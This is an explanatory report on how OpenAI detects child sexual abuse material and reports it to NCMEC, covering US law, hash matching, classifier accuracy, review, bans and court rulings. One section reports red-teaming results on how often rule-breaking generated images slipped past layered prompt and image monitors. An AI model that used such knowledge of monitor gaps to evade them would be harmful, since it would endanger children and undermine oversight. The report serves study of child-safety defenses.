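# How OpenAI detects child sexual abuse material and reports it to NCMEC

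## What US law requires and what happens to a report

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checks users' uploads, requests and generated content for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM is sexual imagery of a person under 18, including some imagery made or altered by computer. When OpenAI finds CSAM, it reports it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a private US nonprofit, reviews the reports and passes them to police in the United States and abroad.

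Federal law requires OpenAI to report the offenses it learns of, but does not require it to look for them. Most of its detection work is therefore voluntary, as is much of what it includes in each report.

### What counts as CSAM

Congress still uses the older term "child pornography." The definition is in section 2256 of title 18, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. A minor is anyone under eighteen, and child pornography is a "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct that meets at least one of these conditions:

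- A real minor took part in the conduct when someone made the image.
- It is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable from," an image of a minor engaging in the conduct.
- Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

For an image generator, the second and third conditions matter most. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor, so a photorealistic generated image can be CSAM even if no child was photographed. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not meet the "indistinguishable" condition.

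The third condition covers turning an ordinary photograph of a real child into a sexual one. The child must be recognizable as an actual person, by face, likeness or some other feature such as a birthmark, but prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is.

In 1996 Congress banned sexually explicit images, including computer-made ones, of what appeared to be a minor. In April 2002 the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that the ban was unconstitutional as far as it covered images made without actual minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "is indistinguishable from" and set a stricter standard of explicitness for these images. The newer wording is narrower, but it still covers some images made without a real child, which was the problem with the 1996 ban.

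Text alone is not CSAM, because the definition requires something visual. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes child pornography as material that "visually depicts" sexual conduct by children. A written sexual story about a child falls outside the definition, but it may be obscenity, a separate category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. If a user tells a chatbot about pressuring a real child for sex or filming a child's abuse, the conversation contains no CSAM, but it may reveal an offense that the company has to report.

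### The duty to report

Section 2258A of the same title, *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, places the duty to report on a "provider." Until 2018, the section defined a provider as either an electronic communication service, which carries messages between users, or a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public. ChatGPT processes users' files and conversations on remote computers, so it fits the second description fairly well.

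A provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts showing an apparent violation of certain criminal laws. Those laws cover making, distributing, receiving and possessing CSAM, child sex trafficking, and enticing a minor into sexual activity. The provider does not need proof of a violation, but a suspicion that such material probably exists somewhere on its service is not enough. Section 2258A does not define "actual knowledge," so it is unclear whether an automated score that no employee has looked at would count.

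The law allows but does not require a provider to report when the facts indicate only that someone may be planning a CSAM offense or is about to commit one. If a user asks for an abusive image and the model refuses, no image exists, so the request could be a sign of a planned offense, which OpenAI can choose whether to report. The request could also amount to an attempt, which several of the listed laws punish, and OpenAI might then have to report it. A company that reports all such requests doesn't have to decide which ones the duty covers.

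Providers do not have to report a drawing that is illegal only under section 1466A, a separate ban on certain obscene images. An earlier reporting law, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, included that section in its list of offenses, but the current list omits it.

Congress demanded very little of the report itself. The provider must give its own contact details and report the facts or circumstances. Everything else that would help an investigator is at the provider's "sole discretion":

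- the user's identity, including email address, IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and some payment information
- when and how the user uploaded, sent or received the material, or how the provider discovered it
- the user's location
- the image or video
- the complete communication that contained it

A company can thus meet its legal duty with a report that gives police almost nothing to work with.

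After filing a report, the provider must preserve its contents for one year, along with any reasonably accessible data that gives context about the material or the person. It must store all this securely and limit which employees have access. It may keep the material longer if the purpose is to reduce child sexual exploitation online.

A provider with at least 100 million monthly active users, such as OpenAI, faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it "knowingly and willfully" fails to report and up to $1 million each time after that. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. The fines do not apply when a provider submits a report that contains little information.

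The section also expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offenses. Because the duty to report depends on actual knowledge, a company that never looks for offenses, and that nobody alerts to them, can go for years with nothing to report without breaking any rule. A low report count is therefore weak evidence that a service is free of abuse material.

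Congress set several of these terms in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, which became law on May 7, 2024. The act extended the reporting duty, which had covered only CSAM offenses, to child sex trafficking and enticement. It lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to a year and raised the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 for a first failure to report and $300,000 for later ones. It also gave providers a year to bring their storage into line with the federal government's cybersecurity framework. Congress did not change the "actual knowledge" trigger, which was already in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022).

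CyberTipline reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). NCMEC attributed this rise to the Act. Reports of online enticement rose from 292,951 to 518,720 over the same period. The tenfold rise in trafficking reports reflects what companies had to report much more than how much trafficking took place, and the same caution applies to any comparison of CyberTipline figures from before and after May 2024.

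For OpenAI, the rules sort out as follows.

| What OpenAI does | Status under section 2258A |
|---|---|
| Scan uploads, requests and generated images | Voluntary |
| Report an apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or enticement offense it knows of | Required |
| Report signs that someone is planning a CSAM offense | Voluntary |
| Give its own contact details | Required |
| Include the user's details, the file or the conversation | Voluntary |
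| Preserve the report's contents securely for one year | Required |
| Keep them for longer | Voluntary, for child-protection purposes |
| Ban the user's account | Voluntary |
| Publish how many reports it files | Voluntary |

Outsiders can do little to check the required part. A provider may disclose what is in a report only to NCMEC, to law enforcement or in response to legal process, and police have their own confidentiality rules. So an independent researcher cannot get a sample of reports from OpenAI to check whether they are complete or correct.

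The *STOP CSAM Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Grassley and Durbin (2026), would make part of a report's contents compulsory where the information is reasonably available. A provider that knowingly left it out would face civil penalties of $50,000 to $250,000. Large providers would also have to send the government a yearly account of their child-safety work, including how many reports they filed, what details they routinely put in them, and an assessment of how well their detection tools work. The government would publish these accounts with redactions, and companies could withhold trade secrets. Providers would still not be required to scan.

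The measure was not yet law on November 17, 2026, when Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that it was in a manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill.

### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC opened the CyberTipline in 1998 and has since handled more than 226 million reports, according to its publication *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports received in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of those and companies sent the rest. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of all reports.

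The companies' reports contained 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million files of other kinds. Only 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were unique, because the same material circulates for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over two decades.

NCMEC therefore starts by separating new files from copies of ones it has already seen. Its analysts label each suspected CSAM file with the type of content, the estimated age range of the children and other details that help police prioritize, such as whether the file shows violence or an infant. They labeled 14.6 million files in 2025. Once a file is labeled, NCMEC's systems detect later copies by their hashes, or digital fingerprints, so staff can focus on newer imagery without having to view the same abuse again. NCMEC also used companies'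 alerts, internal alerts and manual review to identify more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, and escalated them to police.

Next, NCMEC has to work out which police force should get the report, usually from location data such as an IP address. In 2025, 77 percent of reports involved users outside the United States, 9 percent were US-based, and the origin of the other 14 percent was unknown. Within the US, reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces and to other local, state and federal agencies. If NCMEC can tell that a report belongs in the US but not in which state, it makes the report available to federal agencies, as it did about 153,000 times in 2025. Outside the US, it works with police in 170 countries and territories, sometimes through Interpol or Europol.

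Because US law lets providers decide what to include in a report, reports often lack the information NCMEC needs to refer them to local police. More than 10 percent of the reports that companies filed in 2025 did not contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offense occurred. US federal agencies can still see these reports.

NCMEC also sorts reports by how useful they are to police. It labels a report a "referral" if the company gave sufficient information for law enforcement, usually including user details, imagery and a possible location. It labels a report "informational" if the company gave too little information, or if the imagery is viral and many people have already reported it. Most jurisdictions do not routinely review or investigate informational reports, according to an NCMEC note on its data. Since even a thorough report can be marked informational if the imagery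 is viral, a high share of informational reports is a reason to ask questions about a company's reporting, but not proof that the reporting is poor.

In 2025 NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports, which together exceed the 21.3 million reports it received. NCMEC does not explain the difference in its annual report, but double counting is a likely reason because, according to its data note, it counts a report relevant to several jurisdictions in the total for each. The figures also change after publication as companies add information, police send feedback and analysts reclassify files, for example when they find that an image was AI-generated. Small differences between two published totals may only reflect queries run on different days.

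As one direct sign of poor reporting, NCMEC's 2025 report lists twelve companies that each filed at least 100 reports and left out the information needed to determine jurisdiction in more than half of them. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC added that Amazon AI Services and X.AI had improved significantly in the early months of 2026. OpenAI is not on the list. For a company that files at least 100 reports a year, that is only mildly reassuring, because a provider could omit this information from four in ten reports and still stay off the list.

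## How OpenAI finds abuse material in uploads, requests and generated images

OpenAI checks for CSAM when a user uploads a file or makes a request, and again after a model generates an image but before the user sees it. Copies of material that NCMEC or another organization has already verified are fairly easy to find, but new material, which includes everything an image generator makes, is much harder.

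### Matching uploads against known material

To find known CSAM, OpenAI uses hash matching. A hash is a short string of numbers that software computes from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash reflects how the picture looks, so it stays similar after someone resizes or compresses the file, according to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers. Matching has four steps:

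1. A child-protection organization, or a company's own reviewers, confirm that an image is CSAM and add its hash to a list.
2. When a user uploads an image, software computes that image's hash.
3. The software measures how much the new hash differs from those on the list.
4. If the difference is small enough, the upload counts as a match.

A company can check uploads this way without keeping a library of abuse images. It has to decide how small a difference counts as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies, but also more innocent images that look similar.

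OpenAI gets its matching software, called Safer, from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. For videos, the software picks out visually distinct scenes and hashes each one, according to Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025).

OpenAI gets its hashes from Thorn's vetted library and from material that its own child safety team has flagged, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that the library held 6.3 million image hashes and 64 million video hashes in March 2026. One video may account for many of the video hashes, since Thorn hashes videos scene by scene.

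*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a Thorn report, compiles AI companies' accounts of their own safeguards without auditing them. In its answers, OpenAI names another source, Take It Down, an NCMEC service that helps young people get intimate images of themselves removed from online platforms.

Once OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the upload, reports it to NCMEC and bans the account, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Even a chatbot that only writes text needs this check, because OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it.

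### Finding material that is on no list

Hash matching can't find a photograph that nobody has reviewed yet, and such a photograph may show a child who is still being abused. Thorn cites the photo site Flickr, where one flagged image led to 2,000 previously unknown ones and to the rescue of a child.

To find new material, companies use a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples and then scores how likely a new file is to be CSAM. Thorn trains its image and video classifiers on confirmed CSAM from NCMEC and other partners, according to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025). Thorn sells more than OpenAI has said it uses:

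| Thorn product | What it does | What OpenAI says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer Match | Finds known images and videos by their hashes | Uses Thorn's hash matching on uploads |
| Safer Predict, images and videos | Scores files that may be new CSAM | Uses Thorn's classifier on uploads and generated images |
| Safer Predict, text | Labels messages that suggest grooming, sextortion or other exploitation | Describes its own text classifiers instead |

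OpenAI also told Portnoff and Simpson that it had built a classifier for sexual content involving minors in text, images and video, and another that estimates whether an image shows anyone under 18.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Developers have published very little about how accurate CSAM classifiers are. In November 2024 the moderation company Hive began offering Thorn's classifier to its customers. Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024) reports that Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, would not share accuracy figures but said platforms would have no interest in a tool whose flags were wrong 99 times out of 100.

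A classifier that sounds excellent can easily perform badly, because CSAM is so rare among ordinary uploads. In an invented example, users upload 100 million images, of which 1,000 are CSAM. The classifier flags 90 percent of the CSAM (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 CSAM images | 900 | 100 |
| 99,999,000 other images | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

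Only 900 of the classifier's roughly 100,900 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9 percent.

If the developer tests the same classifier on 1,000 CSAM images and 1,000 innocent ones, it correctly flags 900 CSAM images and wrongly flags one innocent image, for a precision of 99.9 percent. An older news report on Safer had the headline *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*. A figure like that means little unless the developer also gives the share of CSAM in the test set.

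A company can cut false alarms by raising the score at which it flags an image, but it will miss more abuse. In the invented example, a stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 0.001 percent and recall to 70 percent. Reviewers would get about 1,000 false flags instead of 100,000, but the classifier would miss 300 CSAM images instead of 100. Without human review, the company would still send NCMEC more innocent images than abusive ones. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that a person reviews every image and video its systems flag.

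Thorn's totals suggest that its customers set strict thresholds. Thorn reported that customers ran 415.4 billion files through Safer in 2025 and that the classifiers flagged about 3.84 million. Even if only a tenth of the files went through a classifier, the classifiers flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of those. But the flagged files are only suspected cases, so the totals can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

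OpenAI released its own CSAM image classifier on November 16, 2026, and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier. In a test on users' uploads, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images for review than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

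These figures are relative, though, so precision could have doubled from 2 to 4 percent or from 40 to 80 percent. Finding as much abuse as the old tool also doesn't show how much both tools missed. Reviewers at OpenAI look only at what a classifier flags, so they have no direct count of the abuse it doesn't flag.

Three outside companies also tried the new classifier, and each measured something different:

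- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a strict threshold.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a figure that also depends on when the company bans people.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. That is recall, but on material that often falls outside the legal definition of CSAM.

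OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, with evaluations on test data and live uploads, results by demographic group, and known limitations. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) called this rare in a field where platforms had relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers. Outside researchers still can't easily repeat the tests because they generally aren't allowed to possess the images.

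Organizations can apply to use the classifier for free. To get approval, they must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes a free review tool that works with the classifier.

### Uploads from other companies' products

Many companies build products that send requests directly to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI scans image and file inputs for CSAM as soon as they arrive, according to its API documentation. If a classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review.

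This holds even under Zero Data Retention, a setting for approved customers under which OpenAI otherwise does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. It also holds under Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026. That system looks for misuse across related requests and shows OpenAI's staff the type and severity of an alert, but not the customer's content. In a footnote to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI justified the exception for flagged images by citing its legal duty to report apparent CSAM.

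The exception covers images but not text. If someone types a request for abuse material into a product with Zero Data Retention, automated checks can still act on it, but OpenAI's staff will normally have no text to review. The company that runs the product may then be the only one able to report the request. OpenAI can withdraw Zero Data Retention from a customer for particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks.

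OpenAI used to exempt some business customers entirely from the scanning if they met strict criteria, according to its *Sora System Card* (2024) and *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI has since closed Sora, its video generator, and shut down the related Videos API on September 24, 2026. The passage on scanning in the current API documentation doesn't mention the exemption, which suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI has ended it.

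Customers with Zero Data Retention must make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and must meet any legal duties they have to moderate and report content. OpenAI also advises all developers to link each upload to a user, run their own hash matching and classifiers, and register to report to NCMEC. It recommends sending OpenAI a stable, anonymized identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person and avoid cutting off the whole product.

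OpenAI's Moderation API scores text and images for harmful content, but it cannot replace these tools. Its "sexual/minors" category covers text only, so a developer who relies on it will not find CSAM in images.

### Checks on requests and generated images

OpenAI's first step against generated CSAM is to remove CSAM from its training data and report what it confirms to NCMEC and other authorities. Removing it may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. After Redmiles's team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

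OpenAI therefore also checks each request and each result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, sets out the sequence for its image generator:

1. Language models compare the request with OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses requests that break them.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded images. OpenAI also analyzes the two together, since an innocent photograph and a short instruction can add up to a harmful edit.
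3. If nothing has blocked the request, the generator makes the image.
4. The monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, reports how much the layers add to each other. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones, and generated 3,112 images. An automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules.

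The image check caught 598 of the 685, or 87.3 percent. The prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Together the checks caught 658, or 96.1 percent, and missed 27. If the checks failed independently, both would have missed about 20 images. The somewhat higher number may mean that requests missed by one check are more likely to be missed by the other.

In "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before it makes an image, 6.7 percent of the images broke the rules, compared with 22 percent in the standard mode. But the two layers caught only 87.5 percent of the rule-breaking images made in thinking mode. In both modes, just under 0.9 percent of all images broke the rules and got through.

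OpenAI published results for Images 2.5 by category. When testers asked for sexual content, 0.52 percent of prompts to one version of the model, Sunburst, led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The figure was 1.04 percent for another version, Flare, and 2.07 percent for Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 193 prompts, in which one, two and four unsafe images got through.

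None of these figures is a CSAM detection rate, because the sexual category isn't split by the age of the person shown. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because the prompts are deliberately hostile. OpenAI has "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors," but neither card includes their results. The November 2026 classifier card covers CSAM specifically, but it evaluates a detector of abusive images and doesn't measure how often OpenAI's generator produces CSAM that gets past every check.

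OpenAI's older system cards don't fill this gap either. The sexual-content results for Sora 2 cover only adults. The first Sora card and the GPT-4o image card do have figures on children, but these measure how well a classifier detected realistic children in pictures, whether or not the pictures showed abuse. In both, recall was about 97 to 98 percent and precision was about 80 percent. In the Sora test, 323 of the 366 false alarms were cartoons or other fictitious images of children, so the classifier rarely mistook an adult for a child.

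### What the law lets OpenAI test

OpenAI argues that US law makes its safeguards harder to test. Companies usually look for weaknesses by red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a malicious user would. But a tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM has created CSAM. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that red teaming with CSAM is illegal even if the material is simulated, and Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that even attempting to create it for a test is a federal crime.

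Some measurement is still possible. OpenAI evaluated its new classifier with NCMEC's help. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that it had written more than 19,000 hostile prompts on child safety and used such tests to assess over 700,000 model responses in 2024, within what the law permits. But companies say they can't seriously try to make a generator produce CSAM, as someone who wants the material would, and count how often its safeguards fail.

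Working through an authorized partner is also slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a Thorn model performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from organizations that are allowed to store and review CSAM. He added that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it were clearer which parts carry legal risk.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed that Congress create a narrow safe harbor so that companies could test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn would limit it to a company's employees and contractors, to keep offenders from claiming the protection by posing as safety testers. The proposal has met political resistance from people who see any such protection as a favor to big technology companies. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for computer security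 research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise.

In its *Memorandum of Support*, OpenAI endorsed proposed changes to New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it expects to give clear legal protection to companies that work to detect, classify and reduce harmful AI-generated content. However, a state law can't remove the legal risk at the federal level. Arkansas already exempts this kind of testing, but testers there are still exposed to stricter federal law.

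Federal law did not protect such tests when Mithani wrote in September 2025. A Senate bill from that year would give companies limited protection from liability for screening their training data for CSAM, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. The bill covers datasets, so it would not settle whether a company may try to make a finished model produce CSAM.

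## From a flag to a report: review, filing and account bans

A flag from OpenAI's software is only a suspicion until a person has checked it. OpenAI described its process in September 2025, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A classifier or a hash match flags an upload, a request or a generated image.
2. A trained reviewer looks at it. Only experts on the responsible teams have access to this material.
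3. If it is CSAM, the child safety team reports it to NCMEC and immediately bans the account.
4. If there is evidence that the abuse is ongoing, the team investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplemental report for priority handling.

OpenAI also responds to reports from users and to notices from outside, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. The September 2025 account doesn't specify how many reviewers there are, how long they take, or whether a second person checks a decision before OpenAI bans someone.

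Supplemental reports add information about what OpenAI calls "egregious" cases, including the production of CSAM and ongoing abuse of a child. They let the company file a first report quickly and add what it learns later. OpenAI includes them in its published total, so one such case can count as two or more reports.

### Conversations that contain only text

OpenAI has described what it reports in several ways, and they don't quite match.

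| What OpenAI has stated | What it suggests about text |
|---|---|
| It reports all CSAM, "including uploads and requests" | OpenAI reports a typed request for an abusive image, even if the model refuses |
| It reports anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM or "child sexual exploitation material" | The second term could include written material, but OpenAI doesn't define it |
| It bans users who seek sexual stories or roleplay about children, and reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved" | A user who writes only text may lose the account without OpenAI reporting it |
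| It reports CSAM or "child endangerment" | OpenAI may report a conversation about a real child that contains no image |

The first three statements come from a September 2025 post, and the last comes from OpenAI's figures for the first half of that year. They are consistent if "requests" means requests for images. On that reading, OpenAI reports a user who asks for an abusive image but only bans a user who asks for a sexual story about a fictional child. This would fit federal law, under which text alone is not CSAM.

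It is less clear what happens when someone asks for a sexual story about a real child they know. The request involves no image, but it may mean that child is in danger. If the user describes abusing a child or arranging to meet one, the "child endangerment" wording suggests that OpenAI would report it, and the law may require a report.

A user who tells an AI system about child sexual abuse may be a victim of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how to respond when users disclose abuse, according to Newsroom America.

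According to OpenAI's own counts, it sent NCMEC slightly more reports than pieces of content in the first half of 2025, so at least some reports had no image or video attached. Those reports may have been about text, or they may have supplemented earlier reports.

### Bans, warnings and notices to developers

In 2025 OpenAI said its standard response to CSAM was an immediate ban. In November 2026 it announced a milder first step for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. A warning interrupts them, explains the consequences and directs them to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's advisers on this approach included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse,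 and two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of similar warning messages.

Looking for existing material is different from trying to upload or generate it, so the warnings don't necessarily contradict the 2025 policy. But if OpenAI now warns some people it would previously have reported, NCMEC will hear about fewer of them. The legal duty to preserve evidence for a year also begins only when a company files a report, so it wouldn't cover a conversation that OpenAI removes without reporting.

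Some banned users open new accounts, and OpenAI has an investigations team that looks for them.

When an offender uses another company's product, OpenAI tells the product's developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. If the developer lets a pattern of abuse continue, OpenAI bans the developer. Developers who send OpenAI an anonymized identifier for each end user can get more useful feedback about violations, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

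These identifiers protect privacy, but with them OpenAI may know an offender only as a string of characters. The developer probably has the email address that police would need, so it has a good reason to file its own report.

### What makes a report useful to police

In April 2026 OpenAI published recommendations on what companies should put in their CyberTipline reports, as part of OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). NCMEC, Thorn and an alliance of state attorneys general gave feedback on them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*. The core of a report should answer four questions, where the information is available:

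| Question | What to include |
|---|---|
| Who? | The suspect's account IDs, email addresses and phone numbers, and any appropriate information about the victim |
| What? | The file, the prompt, related metadata and hashes; whether the item is an image, a video or a chat; whether it seems AI-generated; any sign of imminent harm |
| Where? | Whether the case is in the US, and any location data the company may lawfully share |
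| When? | When the activity happened, when the company detected it and when it reported it, with the order of events |

The prompt matters because an image alone doesn't show what the user asked for. The user may have typed an explicit request, or repeatedly reworded a request that the model had refused.

The AI label helps police decide how to use their time. Without it, they may search for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss a photograph of a real child as AI-generated. OpenAI proposes labeling material as confirmed or high-confidence AI, suspected AI, or unknown. Labeling should be easy for images from a company's own generator and much harder for uploads. OpenAI's new classifier includes a signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated, which could help with uploads.

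For suspected grooming or trafficking, OpenAI recommends including enough of the chat to make its meaning clear, without sending personal data that investigators don't need. It also asks companies to combine related files into one report per user or incident. If a user uploads 50 images and the company sends 50 reports, someone has to work out that they concern the same person. Device IDs and port numbers also help investigators. Many households can share one IP address, and the port number can help an internet company identify which customer was using it.

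These recommendations are for the whole industry, and little public evidence shows how well OpenAI's reports meet them. In its 2025 figures, OpenAI wrote only that reports "may contain" information about the user and the victim, and the illegal content itself. It also said it may file several reports about the same user or item. That fits poorly with the later advice to combine reports, although a new report makes sense when a banned user returns. NCMEC's list of companies whose reports often lacked location information does not include OpenAI, which is a better sign, but the list covers only one of the four questions.

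At least one report led to a prosecution. In Vermont, someone uploaded an abusive image to OpenAI, which reported it to NCMEC. NCMEC sent the report to the state's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, and investigators identified the account's owner. They searched his home under a warrant and reported finding numerous abuse files. Prosecutors charged him with ten counts of possessing CSAM and one of luring, and he pleaded not guilty in June 2025, according to the attorney general's announcement in Vermont Business Magazine's *Burlington resident arrested for possession of child sexual abuse material*.

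In a slower case in Rochester, Minnesota, police received a tip in February about suspected CSAM that someone had uploaded to OpenAI the previous May, KROC-AM News reported. The tip included an email address, which led investigators to a suspect. The nine-month delay could have occurred during detection, review, NCMEC's handling or any other step before the tip reached police. If reports give the times of upload, detection and filing, as OpenAI recommends, police can tell how much of a delay came from the company.

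### Why it matters that a person opened the file

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files. It limits the government, not private companies, so OpenAI can scan its own service without a warrant. If a company has already searched a file, police may usually repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they don't go further than the company did. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file when the company's software matched its hash but nobody at the company opened it.

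In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had already classified as CSAM. Google reported the attachments to NCMEC without anyone opening them, and NCMEC sent them to police unopened. An officer then opened them without a warrant and used what they showed to get search warrants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the officer's search was unconstitutional and threw out the conviction. Google's report had given only a general category for the images, so the officer learned something new by opening them. A year earlier, a California appeals court had approved the same search in a separate state case against Wilson.

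In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that police need a warrant in this situation. It still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion. Both courts reasoned that a hash match makes a file's contents nearly certain, so an officer who opens the file only confirms what the company found.

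That reasoning is much weaker for a classifier, because it can flag an image that nobody has ever reviewed. Human review is therefore especially important for new photographs and AI-generated images, probably even where police may open a hash-matched file without a warrant.

Police can usually open a file straight away if OpenAI's reviewer opened the file itself and the report makes this clear. NCMEC's reporting form lets companies record whether they viewed each file. This matters when a company combines many files into one report, because the reviewer may have opened only some of them. OpenAI recommends human review before reporting, but its list of what to include in a report doesn't mention whether a person viewed the file.

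### Mistakes and appeals

Human review can't make up for images that a classifier misses, and those misses may not affect all children equally. In OpenAI's tests of its new classifier, the main signal detected about 61 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for other racial groups, according to Rodriguez and colleagues.

Human review doesn't prevent every wrongful report. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father who had photographed his toddler for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures, reported him and closed his account. Police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. A similar mistake could happen with ChatGPT, since parents may upload a photograph to ask about a rash. The conversation could help a reviewer recognize such a case, because it shows why the person sent the picture.

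A reviewer can also judge an image correctly but blame the wrong person. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a user says their company used its account for three small website demos. The user suspects that someone stole the company's access key. If so, OpenAI may have found a real offense but punished the company instead of the thief. IP addresses and device IDs can help police distinguish a key's owner from someone who stole it.

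Another post, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, says that OpenAI rejected an appeal and refused to consider another. Neither story is verified, and people OpenAI banned correctly also have a reason to say it made a mistake, so such posts can't show how often wrongful bans happen.

OpenAI says users can appeal through a link in the ban email or through an online form. In *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, it asks anyone who thinks someone else used their account to give the dates and details of any unauthorized charges. A successful appeal doesn't undo a report that NCMEC has already sent to police.

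The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish information about the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rates and refers readers to separate data files for the official figures. It also cautions that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. The EU's category for protecting minors includes other problems, such as dangerous challenges, so its total is a poor measure of CSAM.

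The EU also collects data on users' complaints, but the share of bans that OpenAI reverses would not equal its error rate, because some people who wrongly lose their accounts never appeal and OpenAI may reject valid appeals. The Act allows disputes to go to an outside body, whose decisions would be a more independent check on OpenAI's judgment.

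## What the report counts show and how they compare with other companies'

OpenAI's child-safety disclosures consist of the number of reports it sent to the CyberTipline each half-year and the number of pieces of content in those reports. The 2024 figures below come from WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

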